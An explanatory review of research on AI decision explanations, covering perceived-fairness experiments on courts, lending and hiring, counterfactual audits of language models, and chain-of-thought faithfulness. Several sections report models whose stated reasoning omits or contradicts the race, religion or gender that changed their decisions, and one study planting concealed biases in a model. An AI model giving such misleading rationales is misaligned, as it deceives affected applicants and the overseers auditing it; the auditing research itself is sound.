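Courts that use AI will make some mistakes, and an explanation may not reveal them. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, in which two language models argued opposing sides of real appeal cases from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States, and a third acted as judge. They varied which model argued which side. Across 20 configurations, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 71% of cases on average,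 and over 90% in the most lopsided pairings. These were hard cases in which both sides had reasonable arguments, so a ruling for the better-argued side was not always an error. But a litigant could lose because her opponent had a better advocate, and the explanation she receives could accurately set out her opponent's winning argument without revealing this.

### Better understanding or less scrutiny

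One reading of the Dublin result is that people understood the ruling better. Some who would have appealed saw that the court had considered the case properly, so they had less reason to do so. Others may have wanted an appeal partly to find out why they had lost, and they could learn that from the explanation instead. On this reading the fall in appeals is mostly good, since a hopeless appeal takes the litigant's time and money.

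The other reading is that the explanation reassured people and they looked less closely. Lindermayr and colleagues draw on the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory of how people form judgements. People who are motivated and able to work through the information do so, while others rely on superficial cues and simple rules. For a litigant, the mere presence of an explanation could be such a cue. She could conclude that a court that explains itself is probably fair, even if she doesn't follow the explanation.

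That conclusion can be reasonable. If careless courts found it harder to explain their rulings, an explanation would be some evidence of care. It stops being evidence when anyone can produce a plausible explanation with little effort, or when the institution can choose among several, as in the earlier bank example.

To separate the two readings, an experimenter would need to test both correct and wrong rulings, each with and without an explanation. The following figures for intention to appeal are invented but close to the Dublin averages.

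| Ruling | No explanation | Explanation, if people understand more | Explanation, if people check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.3 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Wrong | 5.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Average, with half of each | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

In both cases, the average falls from 5.3 to 4.4. In the middle column, people are better at identifying wrong rulings than before, and those who should appeal are slightly more willing to do so. In the last column, people are no better at telling right rulings from wrong ones, but they are less willing to object. Psychologists who study perception also separate how well a person can distinguish two things from how readily she says yes.

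In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that ordinary people regard proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge. Giving litigants a hearing and making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap. People seemed to rate human judges as fairer mostly because they believed that the outcome was more accurate and that the judge had considered the case more thoroughly. So people do care about quality when they rate fairness, but they have to rely on their beliefs about it, and an explanation can change those beliefs without changing the quality.

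### Experiments that varied the model as well as the explanation

Early work on explanations paid little attention to whether they were true. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues gave people plausible scenarios of algorithmic decisions with different styles of explanation and measured how just people found the decisions. The researchers said they were not concerned with how faithfully an explanation conveyed the model's logic, but acknowledged that this mattered if explanations were to be more than comforting stories.

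Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, objected that the scenarios were fictional and that the explanations did not all concern the same cases, which made the styles hard to compare. They kept the four styles but used a program to generate the explanations from a working model. The model predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, using data from Broward County, Florida, that are known for racial bias. An influence-based explanation shows how much weight each feature carries. A demographic explanation gives the share of people in each category who had the predicted outcome. A case-based explanation describes what happened to similar people, and a sensitivity-based explanation is a counterfactual explanation for the defendant.

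The participants were 160 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Half of them judged a model trained on the raw data, in which being African American had a weight of 0.177. The other half judged a model trained on data that the researchers had processed to reduce the bias, in which the weight was close to zero (−0.036). Both models were right about 67% of the time. Each participant saw six defendants, and for two of them, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the raw model's prediction. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the software had made each prediction fairly.

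Participants' fairness ratings followed the quality of the predictions. They rated predictions from the processed data as fairer (F(1, 137) = 4.68, p = 0.03), and rated cases in which race was decisive as much less fair than the others (F(1, 144) = 28.86, p < 0.001). Explanations of the particular defendant's case revealed the difference between race-decisive cases and the others better than explanations of the model as a whole. Sensitivity-based explanations revealed it best for the biased model. This makes sense because they stated outright that a defendant of another race would have received a different prediction.

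That last result needs some caution because it was not statistically significant in the first analysis and became so (p = 0.03) only after Dodge and colleagues accounted for participants' existing attitudes. About a third of the participants thought race was a fair or neutral factor to use, and they did not rate the biased model as less fair than the processed one. They presumably read the same sentences about race as everyone else, so their ratings differed because of what they considered acceptable. Less encouragingly, participants who already trusted machine learning gained even more confidence from explanations of the model as a whole.

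Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the design in the invented table, and it favours the reading that explanations help people understand. But the participants were judging strangers and had nothing of their own at stake. The test was also easier because race was decisive in a third of the cases each person saw, although the researchers had found only 23 such cases, against 992 in which it was not. The best explanation also stated the flaw outright, whereas the refused applicant's letter in the loan example mentions her debt but not her mosque.

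People are worse at recognising unfairness from an explanation when a model discriminates through a proxy, a feature that stands in for the protected one, as a postcode can for religion. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compared direct and proxy bias among people who made decisions with a model's help. Explanations helped them recognise unfairness when the model used the protected attribute directly, but had no significant effect on their perception of fairness when it used a proxy. Even where they recognised the bias, their own decisions became less equal between men and women when they had an explanation. The paper suggests that explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions. Affected people differ from these participants because they have a motive to challenge the model, but the result shows that a change in perceived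 fairness may not predict what people will do.

### Empty and random explanations

If explanations work mainly as a cue, then an explanation without any content should work too. The psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues tested this on people queuing for a photocopier in an experiment published in 1978. Someone asked to go first and gave no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one (having to make copies). When the favour was small, with only five pages to copy, the empty reason worked about as well as the real one: 93% and 94% of people agreed, compared with 60% when no reason was given. With 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference. 24% agreed with or without it, compared with 42% for the real reason.

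Malin Eiband and colleagues tried something similar in 2019 with a program that recommends meals. In their laboratory study of 30 people, empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. The sample was very small, and a meal recommendation is a minor matter, closer to the request to make five photocopies than the request to make 20. People facing a real court ruling would have much more at stake and might read the explanation more critically. It is harder to say whether an imagined ruling counts as minor, because participants in the Dublin study considered a serious decision but faced no consequences for accepting it.

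*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) comes closer to testing false explanations. Its 48 participants decided whether to grant parole, sometimes on their own, sometimes with an AI recommendation, and sometimes with both a recommendation and a statement of how biased it was. The bias figures were randomly generated. The paper's main finding is that these statements made people's decisions fairer. This shows that people respond to information about bias, but not that they can detect bias, because the researchers supplied the figures and participants could not have checked them by examining the recommendations.

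None of these experiments gave people a false reason for a decision about themselves and then checked whether they noticed, which would be the most direct test of whether people can assess a decision by its stated reason. The two-model loan example suggests that they often couldn't tell the reason was false unless it conflicted with something they already knew.

### Favourable outcomes

Whether a decision favours people also affects how they judge it. In *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020) tested this by telling Mechanical Turk workers that the site was trying out an algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. They then told each worker, at random, that the algorithm had passed or failed them. They also varied the description of the algorithm. In some versions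 its error rates were very similar across demographic groups, and in others they were high for protected groups.

Workers rated the algorithm as fairer if it had passed them or if it was described as unbiased. Passing had the larger effect, outweighing even a description of the algorithm as very biased against particular groups. Chance alone decided who passed, so workers' results were no evidence of the algorithm's quality.

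Self-interest may not be the whole explanation. A worker who is confident that she deserves the qualification has some reason to think less of an algorithm that fails her. It is reasonable for her to treat her own case as evidence, although one case is weak evidence and her confidence may be misplaced. The experiment does not separate this inference from disappointment. Additional years of education weakened the effect of the result, which could fit either explanation.

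Wang and colleagues also varied how transparent the algorithm's development was. Greater transparency strengthened the effect of group bias on ratings, lowering the biased algorithm's ratings more than the unbiased one's. One would expect this if information helps people tell good systems from bad ones. However, the researchers had given the workers a summary of error rates, which people subject to real decisions rarely get.

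Later work has mostly confirmed that outcomes strongly affect people's judgements. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues) studied 329 people who received topics for a university course. The allocation process was always the same, but the researchers told some participants that a human lecturer had chosen their topic and others that an AI had. Participants' perceptions of the allocation depended on whether they liked their topic, not on who they were told had chosen it. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a comparison of five explanation styles, including one based on audit results. Explanations generally improved people's understanding, but the outcome affected perceived fairness more than the style of explanation did.

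The Dublin researchers avoided this problem by giving everyone an unfavourable ruling, so the ruling cannot account for the difference between their groups. However, their results apply only to people who have lost, and do not show whether an explanation matters more or less to people who have won.

Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied explanations alongside two other things an institution can offer, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision. They told 267 participants in a loan scenario that the process included different combinations of the three. Explanations raised ratings of how well the lender had informed participants, and the chance to contest raised ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight changed either rating. Both ratings contributed to participants' overall view of fairness. The promise of a review can therefore make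 a procedure seem fairer before anyone has requested one, but these ratings don't measure whether a review would correct a mistake.

### What people can tell apart when someone describes the system

Some experiments leave out explanations of individual decisions and describe the algorithm's behaviour directly, to test whether people consider some systems fairer than others at all. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 US participants, 598 in one on hiring and 595 in one on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated similar people equally whatever their group ("fair"), favoured historically marginalised groups ("affirmative") or favoured historically privileged ones ("discriminatory"). The vignettes did not use the last two labels. A control group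 learned nothing about whom the algorithm favoured.

The type of algorithm had a large effect on fairness ratings, accounting for 19% of the variation for hiring and 24% for bail after allowing for the other factors in the analysis (partial η² = 0.19 and 0.24). In both settings, people rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones, and also above the one they knew nothing about. They preferred the affirmative algorithm to the discriminatory one in hiring, but gave the two similarly low ratings in bail.

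Those averages combine groups that judged the affirmative algorithm differently. In the hiring experiment, liberals viewed it as positively as the fair algorithm, while conservatives considered it as unfair as the discriminatory one. In the bail experiment, participants who were not white rated it higher than white participants did. Lima and colleagues attribute these differences to different beliefs about who has been marginalised. White participants in the bail experiment, for example, named racial minorities as marginalised less often. Another possible explanation is outcome favourability at the group level, since people may rate a system higher if it would favour people like them. However, if self-interest were the only cause, men and women should also have differed in this way, and they did not.

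Information about context made no statistically significant difference to participants' ratings of the algorithms. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail decisions, others only said how fair they thought such decisions were, and the rest did neither. Lima and colleagues had expected the paragraphs to increase support for affirmative algorithms. They suggest that personal stories might have more effect than impersonal facts.

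A different kind of context did change people's judgements in an experiment about groups with different underlying rates. If more people in one group repay their loans, or a disease is easier to detect in one group, a model trained on both groups will usually have different error rates for them, even if nobody has treated anyone unfairly. Statisticians call this infra-marginality. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a system that detects cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B" in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*.

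In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three candidates for the final system on a scale from 1 to 7: one that was 88% accurate for both groups, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that was 88% accurate for A and 78% for B. Participants preferred a final system that was equally accurate for both groups when the separate models did equally well or the question gave no figures for them. When the separate models differed in accuracy, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating.

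Participants also considered where the difference might come from. When the group with better results had supplied three or 20 times as much training data, participants had no clear preference among the three systems. When that group had supplied less data, they mostly rated the unequal system as the fairest, apparently because they thought the difference reflected how hard the task was. This sophisticated judgement depends on facts that a patient would not normally see.

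The preference for the unequal system is hard to defend on its face, because a system that is 88% accurate for everyone is better for Race B and no worse for Race A than one that is 88% accurate for A and 78% for B. Tong and colleagues think people anchored on the original figures. Participants with some technical training may also have doubted that a model could reach 88% for Race B and rated the system lower for that reason. The unequal system's advantage over the 88% system was fairly weak statistically (p < 0.1 in three of four comparisons), while its advantage over the 83% system was stronger.

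*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, describes an earlier US experiment with a contrasting result. In that 2019 study, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause found that demographic parity, the simplest mathematical definition of fairness they tested, came closest to people's own idea of fairness in scenarios about predicting crime and skin cancer. The two findings may be compatible, since Tong's participants also preferred equality until they learned of a difference between the groups. If so, the answers to a survey of affected people would depend on which background facts it included.

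### Imagined stakes, online samples and intentions

Participants in most of these experiments only imagined being affected by a decision. The Dublin participants had not lost a case, and those in the bail study were not waiting for bail. Their reactions may have been weaker than those of people really affected, because nothing depended on their answers, or distorted, because they were guessing how they would feel. Wang and colleagues came closer to real stakes by choosing a qualification that the workers might want and telling them only afterwards that the result was random.

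The samples are also unlike the people who most often face such decisions. Dodge and colleagues accepted only workers who had completed more than 1,000 online tasks, and although their study was about bias against African Americans, 78.8% of participants identified as Caucasian. Tong and colleagues recruited through a university computing department, graduate dormitories and data science groups. Of the 380 people who started their survey, 186 did not finish and the researchers excluded another 109, mostly to remove careless answers. That probably improved the data, but it left people willing and able to reason carefully through 28 similar questions. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, people who know more about programming and algorithms tend to regard automated decisions as fairer, so technical samples may overstate how fair other people would find such decisions.

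It is hard to predict the number of appeals from a change in people's intention to appeal. The average fall of 0.93 points after an outcome explanation could mean that nearly everyone became slightly less inclined to appeal, or that about one person in six went from 7 to 1 and the rest did not change. In the first case, the number of appeals might hardly change. Appealing also takes money, time and knowledge of the procedure, and records of real appeals are better evidence of how people deal with those demands.

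A single imagined decision also gives people no chance to learn. Someone who has received several explanations from the same lender might notice that they are always identical, or that following their advice never helps. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022) studied people who dealt repeatedly with an AI-based decision system, and measured retention as well as perceived fairness. Retention is at least a behaviour. An experiment could measure behaviour and compare it with whether the decisions were correct. The experimenter could pay participants according to the decisions they receive, make some of those decisions verifiably wrong, and charge a small fee for an appeal. If explanations improve understanding, participants would pay the fee more often when a decision was wrong.

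## Tests of whether a system's stated reasons match what moved its decision

The mosque and sports club example is a counterfactual test on a single loan file. Researchers run such tests on many applications and also check whether the model's reasoning mentions the fact they changed.

### The counterfactual test step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a language model treats loan applicants differently because of their religion. She takes 2,500 applications and makes two copies of each. In one copy she adds a sentence connecting the applicant with a majority religion, and in the other a sentence connecting the applicant with a minority religion. She leaves everything else alone, runs all 5,000 files, and asks the model to write out its reasoning before each decision. These results are invented:

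| | Majority version approved | Majority version refused |
|---|---|---|
| Minority version approved | 1,280 | 220 |
| Minority version refused | 130 | 870 |

The model made the same decision on both versions in 2,150 pairs and different decisions in the other 350. Some differences would occur even if religion had no effect, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. If chance caused all 350, about 175 should favour each version. In fact, 220 favour the minority version and 130 favour the majority version. That gap of 90 is 3.6% of the 2,500 pairs, so the approval rates differ by 3.6 percentage points (60.0% for the minority version and 56.4% for the majority version).

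McNemar's test shows whether chance could plausibly produce such an imbalance. If b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (220 − 130)² / 350 ≈ 23.1.

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time, and a value of 23.1 or higher would occur less than twice in a million tests. Someone testing many attributes needs a stricter limit than 5%, because about five of every 100 irrelevant attributes would pass by chance. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of attributes. For 100 attributes, the limit is 0.05%, and the probability of the invented result is still far below that.

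The tester then reads the reasoning for the 350 flipped pairs and counts how often the model gave religion as a reason for its decision. She can ignore the other pairs, which show no sign that religion changed the decision. If the model rarely cited religion in the flipped pairs, religion is an unstated factor.

### Unstated factors in hiring, lending and admissions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test so that nobody has to guess which attributes matter. One language model read 30 applications and proposed attributes that might influence a decision. Another wrote the paired versions, a third checked whether each pair differed only in the intended attribute, and a fourth judged whether the tested model's reasoning cited that attribute. The researchers counted an attribute as unstated if the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of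 the flipped pairs.

Tests of seven models from 2025 on three kinds of decision found 52 statistically significant effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points. Some of these effects involve the same factor. In hiring, for instance, six of the attributes were versions of gender, some changing the pronouns and others the first name.

| Decision | Gender | Race, ethnicity or religion | Other factors |
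|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview (1,336 résumés) | Five models favoured women | Five favoured candidates with signs of being Black, mostly names | One favoured Spanish speakers |
| Loan (2,500 applications) | Five favoured women | Two favoured minority applicants | Three favoured good English, two favoured formal writing |
| University admission (1,500 applications) | Three favoured women | Four favoured minority applicants | None |

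Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. The earlier example, in which a bank set a stricter debt limit for Muslims, shows the opposite bias. The researchers suggest that training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence for this.

In one of their loan pairs, which closely resembles the invented test, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 received two applications with identical finances and one differing sentence about the applicant's religion. It refused one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as outweighed by his creditworthiness. It did not cite religion either time. Across 2,500 pairs, it approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion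 in 12.4% of the pairs where its two decisions differed.

In another pair, the same model considered a janitor who reported an annual income of $156,564 and wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application called him Caucasian, the model wrote that this income was "exceptionally high for a janitor", suspected fraud and refused. When it called him African American, the model described a "strong income level" and approved. Either reason could convince someone who saw only one application. The suspicion of fraud is sensible, and the problem is visible only by comparison with the other application, where the model did not raise it.

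xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic characteristics far more often than the other models. For one race attribute in the admissions test, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It guessed an applicant's ethnicity from her name and wrote that she "adds diversity value". Of 30 attributes that were unstated factors for at least one other model, only three were unstated factors for Grok. The researchers ruled out 10 of the other 27 because Grok mentioned them and 17 because they had no statistically significant effect, so the low count doesn't mean Grok was fairer.

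In loan decisions, Grok also sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. This exposes a weakness in the test, because Arcuschin and colleagues count a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it. A model could therefore pass the test by writing that religion is irrelevant, even if religion changed its decision. For an applicant, this would be worse than not mentioning religion, because the reasoning would falsely assure them that religion played no part.

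### Missed factors and imperfect pairs

To measure how many hidden biases the method misses, the researchers planted biases in one model, Gemma 3 27B. They instructed it to let a particular attribute decide loan applications and to hide this in its reasoning. The method found 34 of 40 such biases (85%) and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because the program that checked for citations wrongly counted related words in ordinary financial reasoning as an admission. The method also correctly excluded all 40 biases that the researchers had told the model to state openly.

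This is good evidence that the method works on strong biases, but the 85% figure probably doesn't apply to natural ones. The planted instructions were to always approve one group and always refuse the other, whereas the natural effects averaged 3.4 points. The researchers calculated that a typical test could reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points or more. The method would often miss smaller effects, and it would miss any attribute that the first model didn't propose.

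The other main difficulty is changing one thing at a time. One attempt to test the effect of a longer résumé also added accomplishments, and another, meant to test the prestige of a candidate's school, replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college. The quality check caught both and removed 42% of the proposed attributes overall, but some flawed pairs still got through. In one pair meant to test only formal language, the casual applicant wants a holiday to "have some great times", while the formal one wants to take his family, a difference a loan officer might reasonably care about. Some of the résumés altered to show fluent Spanish also gained experience in translation or bilingual teaching, which is an extra qualification.

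Pairs that change only a name or pronoun leave fewer alternative explanations, but Arcuschin and colleagues caution that the direction of an effect could still partly reflect something else, such as female names appearing more often alongside certain occupations. They also stress that they use "bias" descriptively, to mean a systematic shift in decisions. Whether the shift is wrong depends on the task. Few people would object if a lender preferred a clearly written application because it made the applicant's finances easier to understand, but many would object if the lender penalised her for grammatical mistakes.

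All 52 effects passed a strict version of McNemar's test, yet a third of them have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. This is probably because the researchers calculated the intervals with a method meant for two separate groups, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. For the invented loan figures, an interval that uses the pairing runs from about 2.1 to 5.1 points, while one that ignores it runs from about 0.9 to 6.3. I would put more weight on McNemar's test.

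The 30% limit for citations made little difference, because models tended to cite an attribute either in most flipped pairs or in hardly any. Only 8% of attributes had rates between 20% and 40%. The program that identified citations agreed with human readers, two of the researchers, in 84% of 100 sample cases. Its mistakes were mostly finding citations that weren't there, which would lead the method to miss unstated factors more often than to wrongly report them.

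### Hiring decisions in realistic settings

The hiring results agree with an earlier study that used the same résumés, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). Karvonen and Marks instructed models not to discriminate and then changed the names on the résumés. With a simple prompt, the models invited Black and white candidates, and men and women, at nearly the same rates. When they added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture to the prompt, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

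In three commercial models, the racial gap disappeared when the prompt asked for reasoning before the decision. The gap returned when the prompt also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer could therefore test its system with a simple prompt, conclude that it was unbiased, and then introduce bias by adding one sentence about selectivity.

In the conditions that produced gaps, the researchers searched the models' reasoning for keywords and had another model read it. They found no mention of race or gender as a reason. They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet (the same model as Claude Sonnet 4), which had extra training in reasoning and invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the candidate's race or gender flipped the decision, and the model never acknowledged either in its reasoning. Zero out of 63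 is compatible with a true acknowledgement rate of up to about 5%, and this was one model in one scenario, but these were the cases where an acknowledgement would have been most informative.

Karvonen and Marks also intervened inside the models. A language model represents a text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference as a direction, u, that represents race. When the model read a résumé, they adjusted its activations v so that their position along u was always the midpoint b between the two groups:

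v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Here ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. The adjustment brought the gaps in the four edited open models below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the gap when résumés had no names and signalled race only through membership of an alumni group, such as that of Emory University or of Morehouse College, which is historically Black. The researchers had derived the direction from unrelated texts, so this is fairly strong evidence that the models were inferring race and using it. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems normally lack.

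These studies tested only some of the attributes that could matter to a job applicant. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) added disability and tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Some were pre-trained models, which have only learned to predict text. Others were instruction-tuned models, which have had further training, called alignment, to follow instructions and human norms. The instruction-tuned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. These are relative differences, so they can't be compared directly with the percentage points above. If a model selected 50% of men, a 13% advantage would mean that it selected 56.5% of women.

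To measure the effect of alignment, the researchers compared ten pairs of models that differed only in whether they had been aligned. Alignment made the advantages of women and Black candidates about five times as large, and the disadvantage of disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. Part of the increase may have occurred because alignment made the models more sensitive to applications in general. Pre-trained models gave almost no weight to qualifications either, and alignment made those weights three to four and a half times as large. The pre-trained models' small demographic effects may therefore reflect low sensitivity to the whole application more than fairness.

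The study measured only the models' decisions, so it cannot show whether their stated reasons would have acknowledged disability as a factor. It does show that the direction of an effect for one group does not reliably predict the direction for another. An auditor who tested race and gender and found that both effects favoured the disadvantaged group might wrongly assume that the models did not penalise disabled applicants.

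### How faithful reasoning traces are

The hiring and loan tests are part of a broader line of research on reasoning traces. In an influential early test, published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with worked examples rearranged so that the correct answer was always "(A)". Models then tended to answer "(A)" to the new question and wrote arguments for it that never mentioned the pattern. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) lists several later studies that also found unfaithful traces, as well as work suggesting that a trace tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the problem. A model probably doesn't need a trace to screen a résumé, because it can reach a yes or no without working through any steps.

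*CRoS* (2026) describes a current version of the test. The researchers choose questions that a model answers correctly and insert a hint that suggests a wrong answer. They then calculate

acknowledgement rate = (switches to the hinted answer whose trace admits the hint's influence) / (all switches to the hinted answer).

If a hint changes 80 answers and the reasoning trace mentions its influence in 20 of them, the disclosure rate is 25%. The model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance, because the questions are open-ended and it answered them correctly before the hint was added.

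Arcuschin and colleagues cite a result by James Chua and Owain Evans, who found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged artificial hints in 59% of cases, and other models in 7%. Arcuschin and colleagues then compared two models with a common origin on the loan task, one trained to reason and one not, and found no such difference. Each model had three unstated factors, and each cited about 97% of the attributes that significantly affected its decisions. So a hint may be easier for a model to report than an influence it absorbed during training. The traces still contained plenty of true information about what affected the decisions, even though they left out factors that an applicant might care about most.

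Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 newer models whose weights are public. They asked about matters such as a county's vote on resettling refugees, and gave the model a clue about the user's own views. Sometimes the clue was a plain summary, and sometimes it was raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. Sometimes it came in the user's message and sometimes in a document that a software tool had returned. The researchers then measured how often the answer matched the user's view without any statement in the trace that the model was tailoring it:

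unstated adoption = (share of answers that match the user's view) × (1 − share of those whose trace states the tailoring).

Unstated adoption is the share of all answers that match the user's view without the trace mentioning the tailoring. If half the answers match and 40% of their traces mention it, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. In all 15 models, it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the clue to the user's view came through a tool than when it came in a message. Among matching answers, every model's traces also mentioned the tailoring less often when the model had to infer the user's view. Asking models to attribute each piece of information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four.

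A loan file resembles the less favourable conditions of this experiment, because it often reaches the model as a retrieved document, and religion or ethnicity may be implied by a name or a membership rather than stated. The experiment concerned opinions rather than applications, though, and its measure may have counted some chance agreement as tailoring. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's view, but there were only two sides to choose from, so a model that ignored the clue could have matched that view about as often. The researchers reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without a clue, but some of the traces that mentioned no tailoring may still have been accurate.

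*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) studies short written justifications from recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. Each model plays a game in which it guesses which of two urns a coloured chip came from. Another participant reports the colour of a second chip, and the model estimates the probability that the report is true and explains its estimate. An estimate of 0.5 makes the report worthless, because the report is then as likely to be false as true. The researchers changed only the description of the participant.

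At its higher reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna set the estimate to exactly 0.5 for 46% of reports from people described as Black and 9% of reports from people described as white. One of its justifications for discounting a Black professor was that it "does not adjust reliability based on the participant's race, gender, or profession". That cannot be true across all the sessions, because only the descriptions differed. The statement may have meant only that the model would not rate him lower because of his race. When it did assess Black participants, it trusted them slightly more than white ones (0.85 against 0.81). But it still treated Black participants differently by ignoring their reports more often.

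The justifications also varied with the word used to describe the participant. Luna's justifications cited identity as a reason in 65% of the cases in which it discounted a "Black" participant, but in only 3% of those in which it discounted an "Indigenous" one, although it discounted Indigenous participants even more often. These figures are based on 30 sessions for each description. Across the models, similar justifications accompanied estimates from 0.5 to 1.0, which Arnold and colleagues take as a sign that the text is a rationalisation. Their main example compares two models, which might apply the same consideration differently, so I find the comparison of identical reports within Luna more convincing.

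### What one applicant can learn

A refused applicant gets a plausible reason but can't compare it with the system's reasoning about an altered version of the same application. The white janitor would read that his income did not fit his occupation. Sending in his payslips might even get him the loan, but nothing in the reason would lead him to suspect that his ethnicity had played a part. To find that out, he would have to see the reasoning about the otherwise identical Black applicant, who exists only in the test.

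A published audit of the bank's model would tell an applicant little about her own refusal. In the invented figures, the model refused 1,090 applicants in the majority version and approved 220 of them, or 20%, in the minority version. But if the 130 flips in the opposite direction, from approval to refusal, were all due to chance, then about 130 of the 220 probably were too. Religion would then account for only about 90 of the 1,090 refusals, or 8%. An applicant from the majority religion could be confident that the model took religion into account and still have to conclude that her religion had probably made no difference to her refusal. The share would be larger if some of the 130 opposite flips were real effects of religion on other people.

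Single pairs such as the janitor's have the same limitation. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of a file once, with settings that allow some randomness, so any particular decision might have flipped even if the file had stayed the same. An applicant would need repeated runs of both versions of her file to learn about her own case. If the model approved one version in 70 of 100 runs and the other in 30, religion would clearly matter to her result.

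Most of these tests also examine the model's reasoning trace, which the applicant would not receive. Her refusal letter is written after the decision and may give only one reason, which an employee or another program may have chosen. The letter can omit a factor that the trace acknowledged. For example, Grok might write openly about her ethnicity, and the bank might then mention only her debt. Even if a model's traces are faithful, the bank's letters may not be, so a tester would have to produce the letters for both versions of each file and check those instead.

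A factor the model cites may also have made no difference to its decision. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that the reasoning left out, so they stopped testing an attribute once they found that a model regularly cited it. In the admissions task, they dropped about 80% of the attributes this way before measuring any effect, so they cannot say whether those attributes changed the decisions or only appeared in the text. For the applicant whose letter cites her debt, rerunning the system with a lower debt figure would show whether debt mattered, unless a second ground was enough to refuse her by itself, as in the public housing case. The tester would then have to change both facts together.

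## Ratings given by affected people, and what they measure

An applicant refused by a bank usually can't rerun the bank's model, but she can say what she thinks of its output, and researchers can collect many such opinions as scores. Developers also use scores to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards the kind of answer people rate highly. If people give high ratings to answers that are bad for them, the model may learn to produce more such answers.

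### Datasets that record who gave each rating

Most rating tasks give each item to three to five people and combine their answers into one label, which hides any disagreement. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to measure that disagreement. They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups that combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic groups. Every rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply in each conversation, covering harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. The researchers dropped 19 raters for careless work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation.

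A "yes" to any question made the rating "unsafe", so a reply that discussed a controversial political topic counted the same as one that could help someone hurt a person. About a third of the ratings were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe".

Most raters disagreed with a company safety expert's label in 34% of conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert considered the reply unsafe and the majority considered it safe. The raters may have missed dangers that the expert recognised, or the expert may have applied a stricter standard. A majority label can also hide a large minority, since a reply would still be labelled "safe" if 40 of the 104 raters thought it was unsafe.

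Aroyo and colleagues also compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer, but Latino raters scored highest on a measure of inter-rater reliability. The two measures can differ because reliability discounts agreement that would occur by chance. If two people each call 90% of replies safe at random, they will agree on about 82% of them.

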